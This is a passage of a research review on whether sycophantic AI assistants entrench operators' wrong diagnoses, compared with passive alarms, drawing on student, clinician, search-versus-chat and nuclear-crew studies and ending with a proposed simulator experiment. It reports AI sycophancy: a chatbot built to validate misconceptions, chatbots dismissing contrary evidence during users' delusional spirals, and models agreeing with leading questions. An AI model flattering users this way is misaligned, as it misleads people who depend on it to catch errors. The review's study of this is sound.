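Before and after each session, the students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program. Their wrong beliefs shifted significantly toward the truth with the corrective chatbot, but did not shift significantly in either direction with the sycophantic one. Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but their data better fit the weaker claim that the sycophantic chatbot failed to correct misconceptions. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots, and students who often used language models seemed less affected.

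Bo and colleagues report that 17 of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference between the two chatbots, and five noticed only things such as tone, formatting or depth of explanation. Some students blamed themselves for the worse session. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked open-ended questions. The students rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, but they considered the two equally helpful and reliable.

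The gap in performance is probably larger than it would be with ordinary assistants. Bo and colleagues designed one chatbot to agree, and the list of misconceptions made the other unusually good at correcting people. They also encouraged students to state their guesses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with. In tests with questions based on misconceptions, the sycophantic chatbot's answers were less accurate as well as more validating, so some students may have done badly simply because they followed bad advice. This study also had no group without a chatbot, so the students who used the sycophantic one might have done just as badly alone.

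### Professionals who start out wrong

"False confirmation" occurs when an AI mistakenly validates a person's wrong decision. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Mckee warn that such errors seem very hard to detect. The term covers coincidental agreement as well as sycophancy. In the clinician trials below, the AI did not know what the clinician thought, so any agreement was coincidental, but the trials still show how professionals react when an AI repeats their mistake.

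Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 11 physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone and then with advice from an AI. They made 330 diagnoses in all. More than two-thirds of the errors were false confirmations, in which the AI agreed with a doctor's wrong diagnosis. The doctors had made those mistakes before they saw the AI's advice, so this proportion doesn't measure how much harm the AI did.

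Doctors and AI systems can easily make the same mistakes independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study from 2026, physicians who never saw the AI's suggestion matched its wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). Physicians who did see it matched it in 56.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. An operator and an assistant with similar knowledge may likewise agree on a wrong cause without any sycophancy, and the operator could not tell this agreement from sycophancy.

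Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, found signs that a model's agreement with an expert's mistake affects the expert. In their study, 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they estimated again using figures from an image-analysis model that made real mistakes. When the model's figure was close to a specialist's first estimate and wrong in the same direction, it influenced the final answer more than the first estimate did (weights of 0.60 and 0.25). When the two were far apart, their influence was about equal (0.43 and 0.47). The specialists' average confidence was 3.87 out of 5 in the first case and 3.24 in the second.

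Rosbach and colleagues analysed only cases in which the final estimate was wrong, so their analysis can't show how often false confirmation causes an error. Specialists may also have felt surer about the images on which they and the model agreed even without the model's advice. Half of the estimates had a ten-second timer. Time pressure made specialists follow the model more overall, but contrary to the researchers' expectation, it weakened the extra influence of advice that matched their first estimate.

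*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest count of what happens to initial mistakes. 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions on skin disease, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their first answer was wrong in 215 of 736 cases. The model was right in 171 of those 215 cases, and the physicians corrected themselves in 110 of the 171. In the remaining 44 cases the model was also wrong, though it did not necessarily give the same wrong answer, and no physician reached the right one.

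The physicians had no other new evidence, so they would probably have got those 44 wrong without the model too. The 110 corrections matter more. If the model had seen each physician's answer and agreed with it, and the physicians had then kept their answers, they would have made none of these corrections. They also wouldn't have given up a right answer for a wrong one in 23 cases, so accuracy would have stayed at 70.8% instead of rising to 82.6%. In a setting like this, sycophancy prevents corrections but doesn't make people more wrong than they were, because there is no other check for the agreement to weaken.

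An assistant's agreement could make a doctor less likely to consult a colleague. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a proposal by Kempt and Nagel to accept an AI's opinion as the second opinion unless it differs significantly from the first doctor's. Under that rule, a wrong diagnosis that the AI confirmed would never be referred to another person. Control room operators could fall into the same practice without a formal rule, by calling the shift technical advisor only when the assistant disagreed with them.

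Sources can make a wrong answer more persuasive. When the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the model's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did. They judged the sources after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more likely to think the sources supported it. But an assistant that accurately cites the plant manual on plugged sensing lines could well make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive too.

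### Does the wrong belief last?

Most of these experiments could not show fixation, because no evidence against the wrong belief arrived after the agreement. Participants in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' study gave their final answer within seconds. The specialists in Rosbach and colleagues' study worked with the model only in their second round, and nobody followed them afterwards. None of these researchers confirmed a participant's wrong diagnosis, then presented contrary evidence and timed how long the participant kept it.

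Bo and colleagues came closest, because their students could run the program after each change and see whether its scores had improved. One student stated a misconception to the sycophantic chatbot, which agreed and supplied irrelevant code. The student took this to mean they were on the right track and spent several more exchanges trying to make the code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", the student said afterwards. This resembles the "this and nothing else" pattern of fixation, though it lasted minutes rather than hours.

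Another student wrongly believed that a program was not overfitting, which means memorizing its examples instead of learning a general pattern. The corrective chatbot explained that the program was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice, still disagreed at the end of the session, and gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability. A wrong belief can therefore persist even when the assistant is not sycophantic.

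People can keep making errors they picked up from an AI after its advice stops. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, much as people had classified simulated tissue samples in the earlier *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. A simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for one mix of cells. In a second phase, people who had worked with the AI misclassified that mix 24% of the time, compared with 6% for people who had worked without it. The rate was 15% among AI users whom the researchers had warned about its errors. This is evidence that such errors persist, but the AI had introduced the error rather than agreed with one that people already held.

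The longest-lasting cases come from outside the laboratory. According to Chandra and colleagues, the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 people who became very confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses logs in which chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's belief. Two of the best-known users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect their chatbots were sycophantic, but their delusions continued. These cases became known because they went badly, so they can't show how often agreement has this effect, or whether the same people would have given up their beliefs sooner without a chatbot.

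## Do questions to an assistant invite more confirmation errors than passive alarms?

Control-room crews with alarms fixated on wrong diagnoses long before anyone could question a language model. An assistant adds messages that the operator has to ask for. If asking makes it easier to find support for a wrong diagnosis, an assistant could deepen fixation even in a control room with good alarms.

A person makes a confirmation error when they take a message as support for a diagnosis even though the message is no more likely if that diagnosis is right than if a rival one is. Nobody appears to have compared how often people make this error with alarms and with assistants, so the evidence comes from research on alarms and from experiments on how people search for information.

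### From trigger to misreading

| Step | Passive alarm | Question to an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the message | A reading crosses a limit | The operator decides to ask |
| Who chooses its subject | Engineers, when they set up the alarm | The operator, when typing the question |
| Can the operator's belief alter its content? | No | Yes, through the wording and the choice of readings to mention |
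| How the operator can misread it | By missing it, dismissing it as a nuisance or fitting it to the wrong theory | By taking an echo of the question for a second opinion |

The difference in content can be written as an equation. For an alarm,

P(alarm | state of the plant, operator's belief) = P(alarm | state of the plant)

An alarm sounds according to the state of the plant, whatever the operator believes. The operator's belief can affect an assistant's reply, however, because the reply depends partly on how the operator words the question.

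Alarms still reflect beliefs, but mostly those of the engineers who set them. If engineers misunderstand the plant, their settings will include the same mistake, as happened with the automatic injection at Beznau. Operators' beliefs can also affect alarms, because many control systems let operators temporarily suppress an alarm they consider false.

An alarm's independence also doesn't make it informative. Suppose the cooling pump's low-flow alarm takes its signal from the flow transmitter. It will sound whether the transmitter fails or the strainer clogs. An operator who hears it and assumes the transmitter has failed again has made a confirmation error without asking anyone a question. The high-temperature alarm uses a separate sensor, so it does help distinguish the two faults, but it sounds only once the reactor is already getting hot.

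Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, distinguish slanted questions from slanted attention to the answers. Operators don't ask a passive alarm anything, but they can still easily be selective about which parts of its information they attend to. With an assistant, they can also slant the question. A wrong belief can therefore affect the evidence in more ways when operators use an assistant, but this doesn't establish whether assistants or alarms lead to more errors, because alarms have other problems.

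### Floods and nuisance alarms

On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. In the 10.7 minutes before it, the two operators on duty received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the explosion. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* lists the resulting report as the key incident report on alarm handling. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* says later research for HSE concluded that the refinery's alarm problems were widespread in industry.

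Engineers call a burst like this an alarm flood. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the limits that a British engineering association, EEMUA, published in 1999. Fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset is manageable, and more than 20 is "hard to cope with". Milford Haven had about 13 times the higher limit.

The same article describes two experiments in which researchers at Louisiana State University tested these limits. Students on a pipeline simulator responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. Working refinery operators and pipeline controllers then spent an hour handling alarms at rates from 15 to 30 per ten minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 26 seconds each, a person can handle about 23 alarms in ten minutes, so a queue built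 up at 30. The professionals kept up with the high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones.

That is sensible triage, but it could hurt a crew with a wrong diagnosis. Engineers usually assign priority by how urgently a condition needs a response, not by how well the alarm would distinguish one explanation from another, so a low-priority alarm may be the one that refutes the crew's theory. The experiments can't show how often this happens, because the article reports how quickly people handled alarms but not whether they understood the fault.

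Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, found that the rate at which alarms arrived affected detection of the relevant ones, but the share of alarms that were relevant did not. Relevant alarms made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total, and a new alarm arrived every one, four or eight seconds. However, participants were looking for designated targets, which is easier than working out which alarms matter. The result also doesn't show what happens when the same alarm has been wrong for months.

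Operators learn to ignore an alarm that keeps sounding when nothing is wrong, much as the Three Mile Island crew discounted a drain pipe that was always hot. Such a nuisance alarm can still carry information. Suppose the reactor's high-temperature alarm sounds on one night in ten when cooling is normal, and on nine nights in ten when the strainer is clogged. For an operator who is 60% sure of the transmitter and 40% sure of the strainer, the chance that the transmitter is to blame should fall to

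(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14

An operator who hears a correct alarm but thinks "that one always goes off" will stay at 60% and keep the wrong diagnosis.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report several of these problems in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students. Some of those whose display did not rank alarms by priority couldn't tell which alarm was critical, so they followed the wrong procedure. They went back to the right one after the first attempt failed, so they were confused rather than fixated. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and none managed it.

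### What people ask when they can choose the question

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) comes closest to testing this question, by comparing a chat system with web search. The researchers asked 115 Americans to research a political issue, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. Forty people used a web search page, 38 used a chat system built on GPT-4, and 37 used the same chat system with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents, roughly balanced between the two sides, and the researchers instructed the chat systems to stay neutral.

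Participants had to enter at least three queries. Coders who did not know which system each query came from marked it as confirming the person's existing opinion, opposing it or neither. For example, a query about "the benefits" of funding sanctuary cities is confirming if the person favours funding them. The researchers then subtracted each person's share of opposing queries from their share of confirming ones. They made similar subtractions for the sentences in the essays and for participants' ratings of two new articles, one on each side, which participants read afterwards.

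| Average result | Web search | Chat | Chat with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of confirming queries | 1.5 points | 15.0 points | 16.2 points |
| Shift toward existing opinion (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Excess of confirming sentences in the essay | 35.4 points | 34.8 points | 34.8 points |
| Extra agreement with the congenial article (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
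| Extra trust in the congenial article (five-point scale) | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Chat users slanted their questions about ten times as much as web searchers did. But most queries in the experiment were neutral, with about 20% confirming and 5% opposing. Users' attitudes and essays did not differ between the systems, perhaps because the neutral chat systems gave balanced answers even to slanted questions.

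The ratings of the new articles are harder to dismiss. People who had used chat sided more strongly with the article that agreed with them, although for trust only the chat version with links differed significantly from web search. These ratings are the closest the experiment comes to measuring how people treat the next piece of evidence, which is the problem in a fixated crew. But the articles were about politics, where no instrument reading could show that a participant was wrong.

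In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used documents and instructions to bias some chat systems toward each user's opinion and others against it. The excess of confirming queries was 42.9 points with the agreeing system, 15.6 with the neutral one and 12.3 with the opposing one. Users did not rate the agreeing system as significantly more biased in their favour than the neutral one. Agreement therefore changed what people asked next, apart from any effect on their confidence. An operator whose assistant accepts the transmitter diagnosis may then ask an even more leading question.

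Web search is a poor substitute for an alarm because a web searcher, like a chat user, decides when to search and what to search for. The experiment therefore compares two ways of asking. An alarm involves no query, so its excess of confirming queries is zero by definition, and that figure doesn't measure how the operator interprets the alarm. Web searchers also had to choose which results to open, and on average they clicked on 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't, although their queries showed almost no slant. An operator with a hundred flashing alarms has a similar choice about which ones to look at.

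Leung and Urminsky give another reason to doubt that chat is always worse than search. In one of their 21 studies, people wrote a search term for each of six topics, and between 9% (crime rates) and 34% (the economic effects of coronavirus) of the terms leaned in one direction. The direction correlated weakly with people's existing beliefs. In later studies, the researchers assigned people one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", and measured how far apart their beliefs were after they read the results.

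The two groups' beliefs ended up closer together with ChatGPT than with Google on nuclear energy (0.50 versus 1.39 standard deviations apart), further apart on crime rates (0.53 versus 0.29), and about equally far apart on gas prices (0.53 versus 0.54). Beliefs diverged even though ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the opposite view. The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

Few people slanted their searches on purpose. In several of Leung and Urminsky's studies, between 5% and 11% said they had been trying to confirm what they believed, and the results held when those people were excluded. Telling operators not to seek confirmation would probably not help, since most of them would think they weren't doing it. Having people search a second time did not help, and an operator who asks again in the same frame of mind is likely to ask much the same question.

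In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) examined 11,000 health conversations from public collections of chatbot logs. They counted a question as leading if it named a treatment and asked whether it would work, instead of asking what would work best. About 23% of the messages that asked about treatment were leading, and about a third of the conversations that discussed treatment had at least one leading message. "Is it the transmitter?" would count as leading by the same test. Leading questions often followed an earlier question about treatment, so they may become more common as a person forms a theory.

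Two clinicians reviewed 75 of the leading questions and agreed that 18 (24%) asked about an inappropriate treatment. If that sample is typical, roughly one treatment message in 20 was a leading question about an inappropriate treatment. Operators might ask such questions less often than patients because they know more, or more often because they are more likely to have a theory before they ask. No comparable count exists for control rooms.

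Nobody seems to have repeated the count of slanted queries with a newer model. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) came closest in *Search or Chat?*, where 194 people researched a debated topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini. Attitudes grew stronger for 16.3% of chatbot users and 17.7% of searchers. The two groups were equally certain at the end and had learned roughly the same number of new arguments. This supports the earlier finding that attitudes don't differ, but Yu and Karatoprak Ersen did not code the queries for slant or ask people to judge new evidence afterwards.

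In a longer and less reassuring study, *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) assigned people to learn about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google over eight days and to keep a diary. The diaries suggested that people using ChatGPT asked narrower questions and explored less of the subject. On average they also did worse on the final test, especially where they had to apply or evaluate what they had learned. Exploring narrowly makes someone who asks about the transmitter less likely to come across the strainer, though it is not the same as confirming a belief.

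### What alarms leave out

Alarms look better in this comparison partly because they give so little information. An alarm shows that a temperature is high or a flow is low but rarely identifies the cause. *OperAItor* (2026) notes that the operator must still interpret the alarms, find the likely cause, assess the possible responses and act before the protective systems shut the plant down. *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds that the symptoms of a fault are often subtle and vary with the state of the process. An operator with a wrong theory can use it to explain whatever the alarms leave unexplained.

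An assistant can connect readings that an operator would consider one at a time. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), researchers gave a language model 31 live measurements from an experimental rig. The rig showed a voltage and a current but was producing no power, which might have suggested broken equipment. The model concluded that the control rods were fully inserted and flagged readings that made no physical sense, such as negative flow rates. The measurements came straight from the instruments, so no one had selected them to fit a theory.

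That case was easy, though, because the position of the rods was among the 31 measurements, the rig was idle before a planned start-up, and no one had suggested a wrong cause to the model. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) reports a harder test, using simulated alarm floods in telecommunications networks, where one fault sets off alarms on many devices. A language model identified the faulty device 60.0% of the time, or 62.5% when it could query a map of the network. A one-line rule that picked the device with the earliest critical alarm did better, at 65.0%.

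The rule's success doesn't fully carry over to a process plant. It works in networks because a broken device often raises its own alarm, but a clogged strainer has no sensor. At the pump, the earliest alarm would probably come from the flow transmitter, so the rule would lead to the same wrong diagnosis the operator made. The result is still evidence against assuming that a language model will interpret a flood of alarms better than a much simpler method.

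An assistant could also form its own wrong theory from the readings. In the search tests by Xiao and Yu, models' own hypotheses affected accuracy less, and less consistently, than correct suggestions from users did. The two kinds of hypothesis differed in content and in how often they were correct, so the results don't show whether a model's own wrong theory would mislead it less than an operator's.

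### A room with both

Perhaps the two channels shouldn't be ranked by how easily they are misread, because alarms detect trouble and assistants explain it. A plant that adds an assistant should still keep its alarms, but it shouldn't depend on them alone. Human Factors 101 quotes HSE's principle that ultimate safety "should not rely on operator response to a control system alarm", which is why plants also have automatic protection.

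This objection is right that the practical choice is between alarms alone and alarms with an assistant, but the question still matters because each channel can affect how the operator uses the other. An operator who has just read three paragraphs about plugged sensing lines will interpret the next low-flow alarm differently. A high-temperature alarm can also interrupt a conversation about sensing lines that would otherwise have continued for another half hour.

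In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), people chose from several thousand events in New York using menus and filters, a chat assistant, or both. People with only the chat assistant valued their choices least and took about 26% longer. Without a menu in view, they asked for what they assumed was available, and the results reflected those assumptions. It is somewhat encouraging that people with both did about as well as people with menus and filters alone. Whether the chat ran on an old model or a new one made no difference. Like the menu, an alarm panel keeps in view things the operator hasn't thought to ask about.

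Most of the people who did badly with chat were browsing. Those looking for a particular artist or team did as well with chat as with filters. A fixated operator is more like the people who were looking for something particular, and will easily find information about flow transmitters.

People who have two sources available do not always use one to check the other. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could look anything up elsewhere. Some checked every answer and others checked none, and the decision depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) studied 22 people who had web search and chat on the same page. Participants grew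 more confident in wrong answers, particularly after using the chat.

Everyday browsing shows a similar pattern. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026), who work for an AI company, analysed browsing records from the United States and Britain. About 34% of sessions with a chat assistant included no other web page or search, while about 20% of the same people's search-engine sessions went no further than searching. This doesn't show that assistants discourage checking, because people may bring them the questions that don't need it.

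Alarms have one clear advantage over all these ways of checking, because nobody has to decide to consult them. An operator who never thinks to check the assistant's answer will still hear the high-temperature alarm, though the alarm won't help if the operator then explains it away.

Operators may also ignore the assistant. In the formaldehyde study by Amazu and colleagues, one group had an AI system that offered suggestions unprompted, so it worked more like an alarm than a chatbot. Several participants didn't notice its suggestions at first, and many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures. When the suggestions and procedures seemed to conflict, participants tended to stop using the AI. A crew that did this would avoid the AI's bad advice but also miss its good advice.

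The evidence makes it likely that operators with a wrong diagnosis would slant some of their questions to an assistant, and that an agreeable assistant would lead them to slant more. Alarms can't go wrong in that way. It is still unknown whether questions would lead to more confirmation errors overall than alarms, because alarm floods, nuisance alarms and alarms that fit the wrong theory also produce errors, and nobody has measured how many.

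### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could settle much of this in a control room simulator. Every crew would face the same misleading fault, perhaps the clogged strainer. The log would show last month's transmitter failure, and someone at shift handover would mention that the transmitter has been acting up. The software would record each crew's first diagnosis before the crew could use an assistant, and the main comparison would include only crews that blamed the transmitter.

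Crews would be assigned at random to one of three conditions, with the same alarms in each:

| Condition | What the crew has | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms alone | Alarms, procedures and instruments | Nothing, as there is no assistant |
| Told | The same, plus an assistant | The crew's question as typed, with live readings |
| Not told | The same, plus an assistant | The live readings and the question with the crew's hypothesis removed |

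Crews in both assistant conditions would type their questions in the same way, but in the "not told" condition a filter would remove the hypothesis before the question reached the model. Any difference between those two conditions would come from whether the model received the hypothesis. Comparing "told" with "alarms alone" would show whether adding an ordinary assistant makes matters worse.

At a fixed moment the motor current would fall, and some minutes later the high-temperature alarm would sound. The main measure would be the time from the fall in current until the crew abandoned the transmitter diagnosis. Some crews would still hold that diagnosis when the session ended. Leaving them out of the average would exclude the most fixated crews, so the researchers should compare the share of crews still holding the diagnosis at each minute. They should also record which instruments people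 looked at and how they explained each alarm, since a crew can take an alarm as support for its diagnosis.

This experiment would need many crews. Suppose a mistaken crew is half as likely to change its mind in any given minute when the assistant has been told the hypothesis. By the standard formula for comparing times to an event, researchers would need to see about 65 crews change their minds across two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. That requires at least 33 crews per condition, or about 100 across all conditions, and more if some crews never change their minds. Amazu and colleagues recruited 92 people for four groups, but most were students working alone. Putting each crew through several different faults, with a different condition each time, would reduce the number of crews needed.

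If "told" crews held on to the wrong diagnosis longest and "not told" crews did no worse than crews with alarms alone, the cause would be the operator's hypothesis in the question, and leaving it out would be a reasonable fix. If crews in both assistant conditions were slower than those with alarms alone, the more likely explanation would be that any assistant draws attention away from the panel. If both were faster, an assistant would be worth having even if it sometimes agreed with a mistake.

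Some sessions should use a transmitter that really has failed. Otherwise an assistant that talked every crew out of their first diagnosis would get a perfect score.

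## Would trained crews who follow procedures be affected?

The crew at Three Mile Island had to diagnose the problem before they could decide what to do. After the accident, the writers of reactor emergency procedures tried to remove that need. If they fully succeeded, a wrong diagnosis would do little harm, even if an assistant agreed with it. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) put 22 trained crews through simulated emergencies to find out how much the crews still had to work out for themselves when using the procedures.

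### What changed after 1979

According to a National Academies panel that advised the NRC, the industry's main changes were to improve training, begin acquiring plant-specific simulators, upgrade emergency procedures and add displays that group the most important safety readings.

Older emergency procedures each dealt with a particular fault, so a crew had to identify the fault to pick the right one. Newer procedures start from symptoms. A step names a reading and its expected value. If the reading is as expected, the crew goes on to the next step, and if it isn't, they follow the instructions in a second column. In one step, for example, the crew checks that pressurizer pressure is above 1,830 psi and starts emergency injection if it is lower. They don't need to know why the pressure is low. A procedure like this for the cooling pump might have the operator start a standby pump whenever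 the reactor passed a certain temperature. That would protect the reactor whether the transmitter had failed or the strainer had clogged.

Some instructions apply throughout a procedure. In one procedure that Roth and colleagues studied, a foldout page called for emergency injection if the pressurizer level fell below 4% or the coolant came within 30 degrees of boiling. At Three Mile Island, the level was high but the coolant was boiling. The second condition would have required the crew to keep injecting, however full they thought the loop was.

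Crews also track a few critical safety functions, such as stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core and removing heat through the steam generators. Each function has a status tree, a short series of questions about plant readings that leads to a colour from green to red. If the result is red, the crew turns to a procedure for restoring that function, whatever they think caused the trouble.

The shift technical advisor watches these trees and advises the crew but doesn't work the controls. The advisor is supposed to be free to take a wider view, but in several of the crews that Roth and colleagues studied, the advisor was also the shift supervisor. The National Academies panel still listed how best to fit the advisor into the crew as an open question.

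### Two emergencies in four versions

Eleven crews from each of two American plants took part during their regular retraining. Some were working shift crews and others were administrative staff who kept up their licences. Most crews had four or five people. The researchers dropped a few runs because too many of the crew knew what would happen or because emergency injection had started by accident, which left 38 runs. They then searched the videotapes for actions that no written step had told the crews to take.

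In the first emergency, coolant leaked through faulty valves into a cooling system built for much lower pressure. That system's relief valve emptied into a drain tank inside the containment building. The tank burst and set off radiation alarms, so the fault looked like an ordinary leak inside containment. In one version a pipe then burst in the building next door, and in the other the leak broke through a heat exchanger into a third system.

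The second emergency closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. The steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew, following the procedure, briefly opened the relief valve on the pressurizer. The valve then failed to close fully, although the panel showed it as closed. Pressure fell, the pressurizer level eventually rose, and the drain tank filled. The crew got the water supply back in only one of the emergency's two versions.

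| Version | Runs | What the written steps left to the crew | How crews went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden leak, burst pipe | 11 | Finding the leak and closing it off | Two crews ended up believing in two separate leaks, and a third never got beyond "some problem" in the low-pressure system |
| Hidden leak, broken heat exchanger | 9 | The same, because eight crews had no written route to the right procedure | One crew found the problem late, by chance, and never closed off the heat exchanger |
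| Water supply lost for good | 8 | Finding the relief-valve leak and deciding whether to start injection | Three crews never identified the leak |
| Water supply recovered | 10 | The same, plus deciding which steps no longer applied | Two crews never suspected the relief valve |

### What the crews had to work out

In the burst-pipe version, the procedure eventually told crews to identify and isolate the leak but didn't tell them how. An alarm from the low-pressure system had sounded shortly before the reactor shut down, and six of the 11 crews were unaware of it. The other five noticed it, checked that system's readings and saw that they were abnormal. Four of the six crews unaware of the alarm didn't identify the problem until an instructor, playing a worker in the next building, phoned them with a strong hint.

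One crew missed the alarm and didn't get the hint, but found the leak anyway. They knew only that something was filling the drain tank, so they used the plant drawings to check everything that could flow into it. They decided the source was the coolant pump seals. Before closing the valves on that line, they asked what harm closing them could do, and afterward they watched the pressure. It kept falling, and within about two minutes somebody said, "So that wasn't it apparently." They went to the alarm printout, found the alarm they had missed and traced the leak. This crew was wrong for a while but never fixated, because they chose a test that could prove them wrong and accepted the result.

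Five crews in this version began with an implausible explanation, and three of them replaced it with a better one. In all three, the better explanation came from someone other than the person who proposed the first. That fits the finding by Woods and colleagues that a fresh point of view usually breaks a fixation, though here it came from someone who had been in the room all along.

In the heat-exchanger version, five of the nine crews realized early that this was no ordinary leak because coolant was disappearing fast, yet pressure and humidity in the containment building were not rising as they should. Later, one crew got stuck in a loop between two procedures because the pumps were only just keeping up with the leak. The technical advisor noticed the loop and found a way out.

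### Where a private hypothesis gets in

Some symptom-based steps require crews to interpret a reading as well as take it. In one step of the leak procedure, crews checked for a broken steam line by judging whether pressure in all the steam generators was "stable or increasing". In 12 runs the pressure was falling when the crew reached this step, and in nine of them the crew answered that it was stable. Their training allowed this, because a crew that is deliberately cooling the plant should expect the pressure to fall. These crews interpreted the fall correctly every time, but they had to decide what was causing it before they could answer.

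One supervising operator, the person who reads the procedure aloud, also considered that "no" would send the crew round a loop in the procedure, while "yes" would take them toward the cooldown they wanted. The crew then agreed on "yes". If they had asked an assistant to confirm that answer, it might well have agreed.

Crews can also decide that a step doesn't apply. After recovering the water supply, the crews returned to a procedure with steps that could have undone the recovery, and the guidance behind the procedures told them to use their judgment. Seven crews reached the step that calls for injection when pressure is below 1,830 psi. Pressure was below that value for all seven, but they all decided not to start injection because they attributed the low pressure to the cooldown they had caused. Five crews were right about the cause, but the other two missed a leaking relief valve.

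An assistant that always agreed with "it's just the cooldown" would thus have been right in five cases out of seven and wrong in the two with a leak. Crew members also sought agreement from each other. In one of the five crews without a leak, an operator asked, "We don't have any indications of an RCS leak, right gentlemen?" (RCS is the reactor coolant system). Some language models tend to agree with leading questions like this. The others in the crew agreed too, but the technical advisor then went through the pump seals, the containment pressure, the radiation monitors and the water level in the reactor.

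The opposite problem appeared when crews never recovered the water supply. The procedure included a caution that manual injection might be needed "if conditions degrade". Six of the eight crews discussed injecting while the reactor was losing water, and four decided against it because they could find no instruction to do so. In the debriefing, six crews said they thought they had to wait for a specific threshold. These crews were deferring to the procedure, so it would be wrong to call them fixated. An assistant could have helped them by pointing out the caution, which only four of the eight had read aloud.

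### Do procedures make diagnosis unimportant?

Roth and colleagues estimate that about 10% of crews misjudged the fault, or roughly one crew in each version. That seems low for the relief-valve leak. Three crews had closed the backup valve as a matter of routine, so they never had a leak. Of the 15 that did have one, five had not identified it when their run ended. A third is a lot for a fault that had already destroyed a reactor, even though some of those crews might have found it with more time and one was an unusual case described below.

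Two of the five crews came closest to fixation. One attributed the rising pressurizer level to the let-down line being out of service. The crew kept to this explanation as the water level in the reactor dropped below 80%, although it could not account for the steam bubble forming there. The other crew considered injection early, but the shift supervisor said the symptoms weren't due to a leak, and for a long time the crew attributed them to the cooldown. They started injection after the technical advisor saw that the coolant was too close to boiling, which met the condition on the foldout page.

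The second crew took the right action even though their diagnosis was wrong and they never suspected the relief valve. Symptom-based procedures are meant to work this way, and this case is the best evidence for the view that fixation no longer matters much. Roth and colleagues accept that the procedures would eventually have led every crew to protect the core.

But a good deal of damage can occur before the procedures eventually force the right response. Diagnosis therefore still affected how bad the accident got, if not whether the core survived. In the version without a water supply, the procedures would not have forced a response to the loss of core cooling until the reactor's water level fell below 40%. In the version with the hidden leak, a crew that recognized the problem early might have closed off the leak before the pipe burst. After that, a real leak of this kind could no longer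 be stopped. A crew that quickly found the relief-valve leak closed the backup valve before the drain tank burst, which kept radioactive water from spilling into the containment building.

Crews' own theories help them catch mistakes in following the procedure, so having no theories would not be safer. In three of 20 runs, a crew missed a branch in the procedure and carried on down the wrong path. Each time, the crew caught the mistake within two steps because the instructions no longer made sense to them. An assistant that reinforced a wrong theory would make such mistakes harder to catch. It would also weaken the procedure's protection against errors in the crew's understanding, but only at steps that call for judgment. The study found such steps in all four versions.

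Crews also use these procedures only when a fault shuts the reactor down. An operator trying to explain a low flow reading while the reactor is still running may have no written step that overrides a wrong guess.

### Would the results from students carry over?

The experiments on agreement mostly tested people working alone, many of them students or online volunteers. Control-room crews differ from these participants in several ways that should help them resist fixation.

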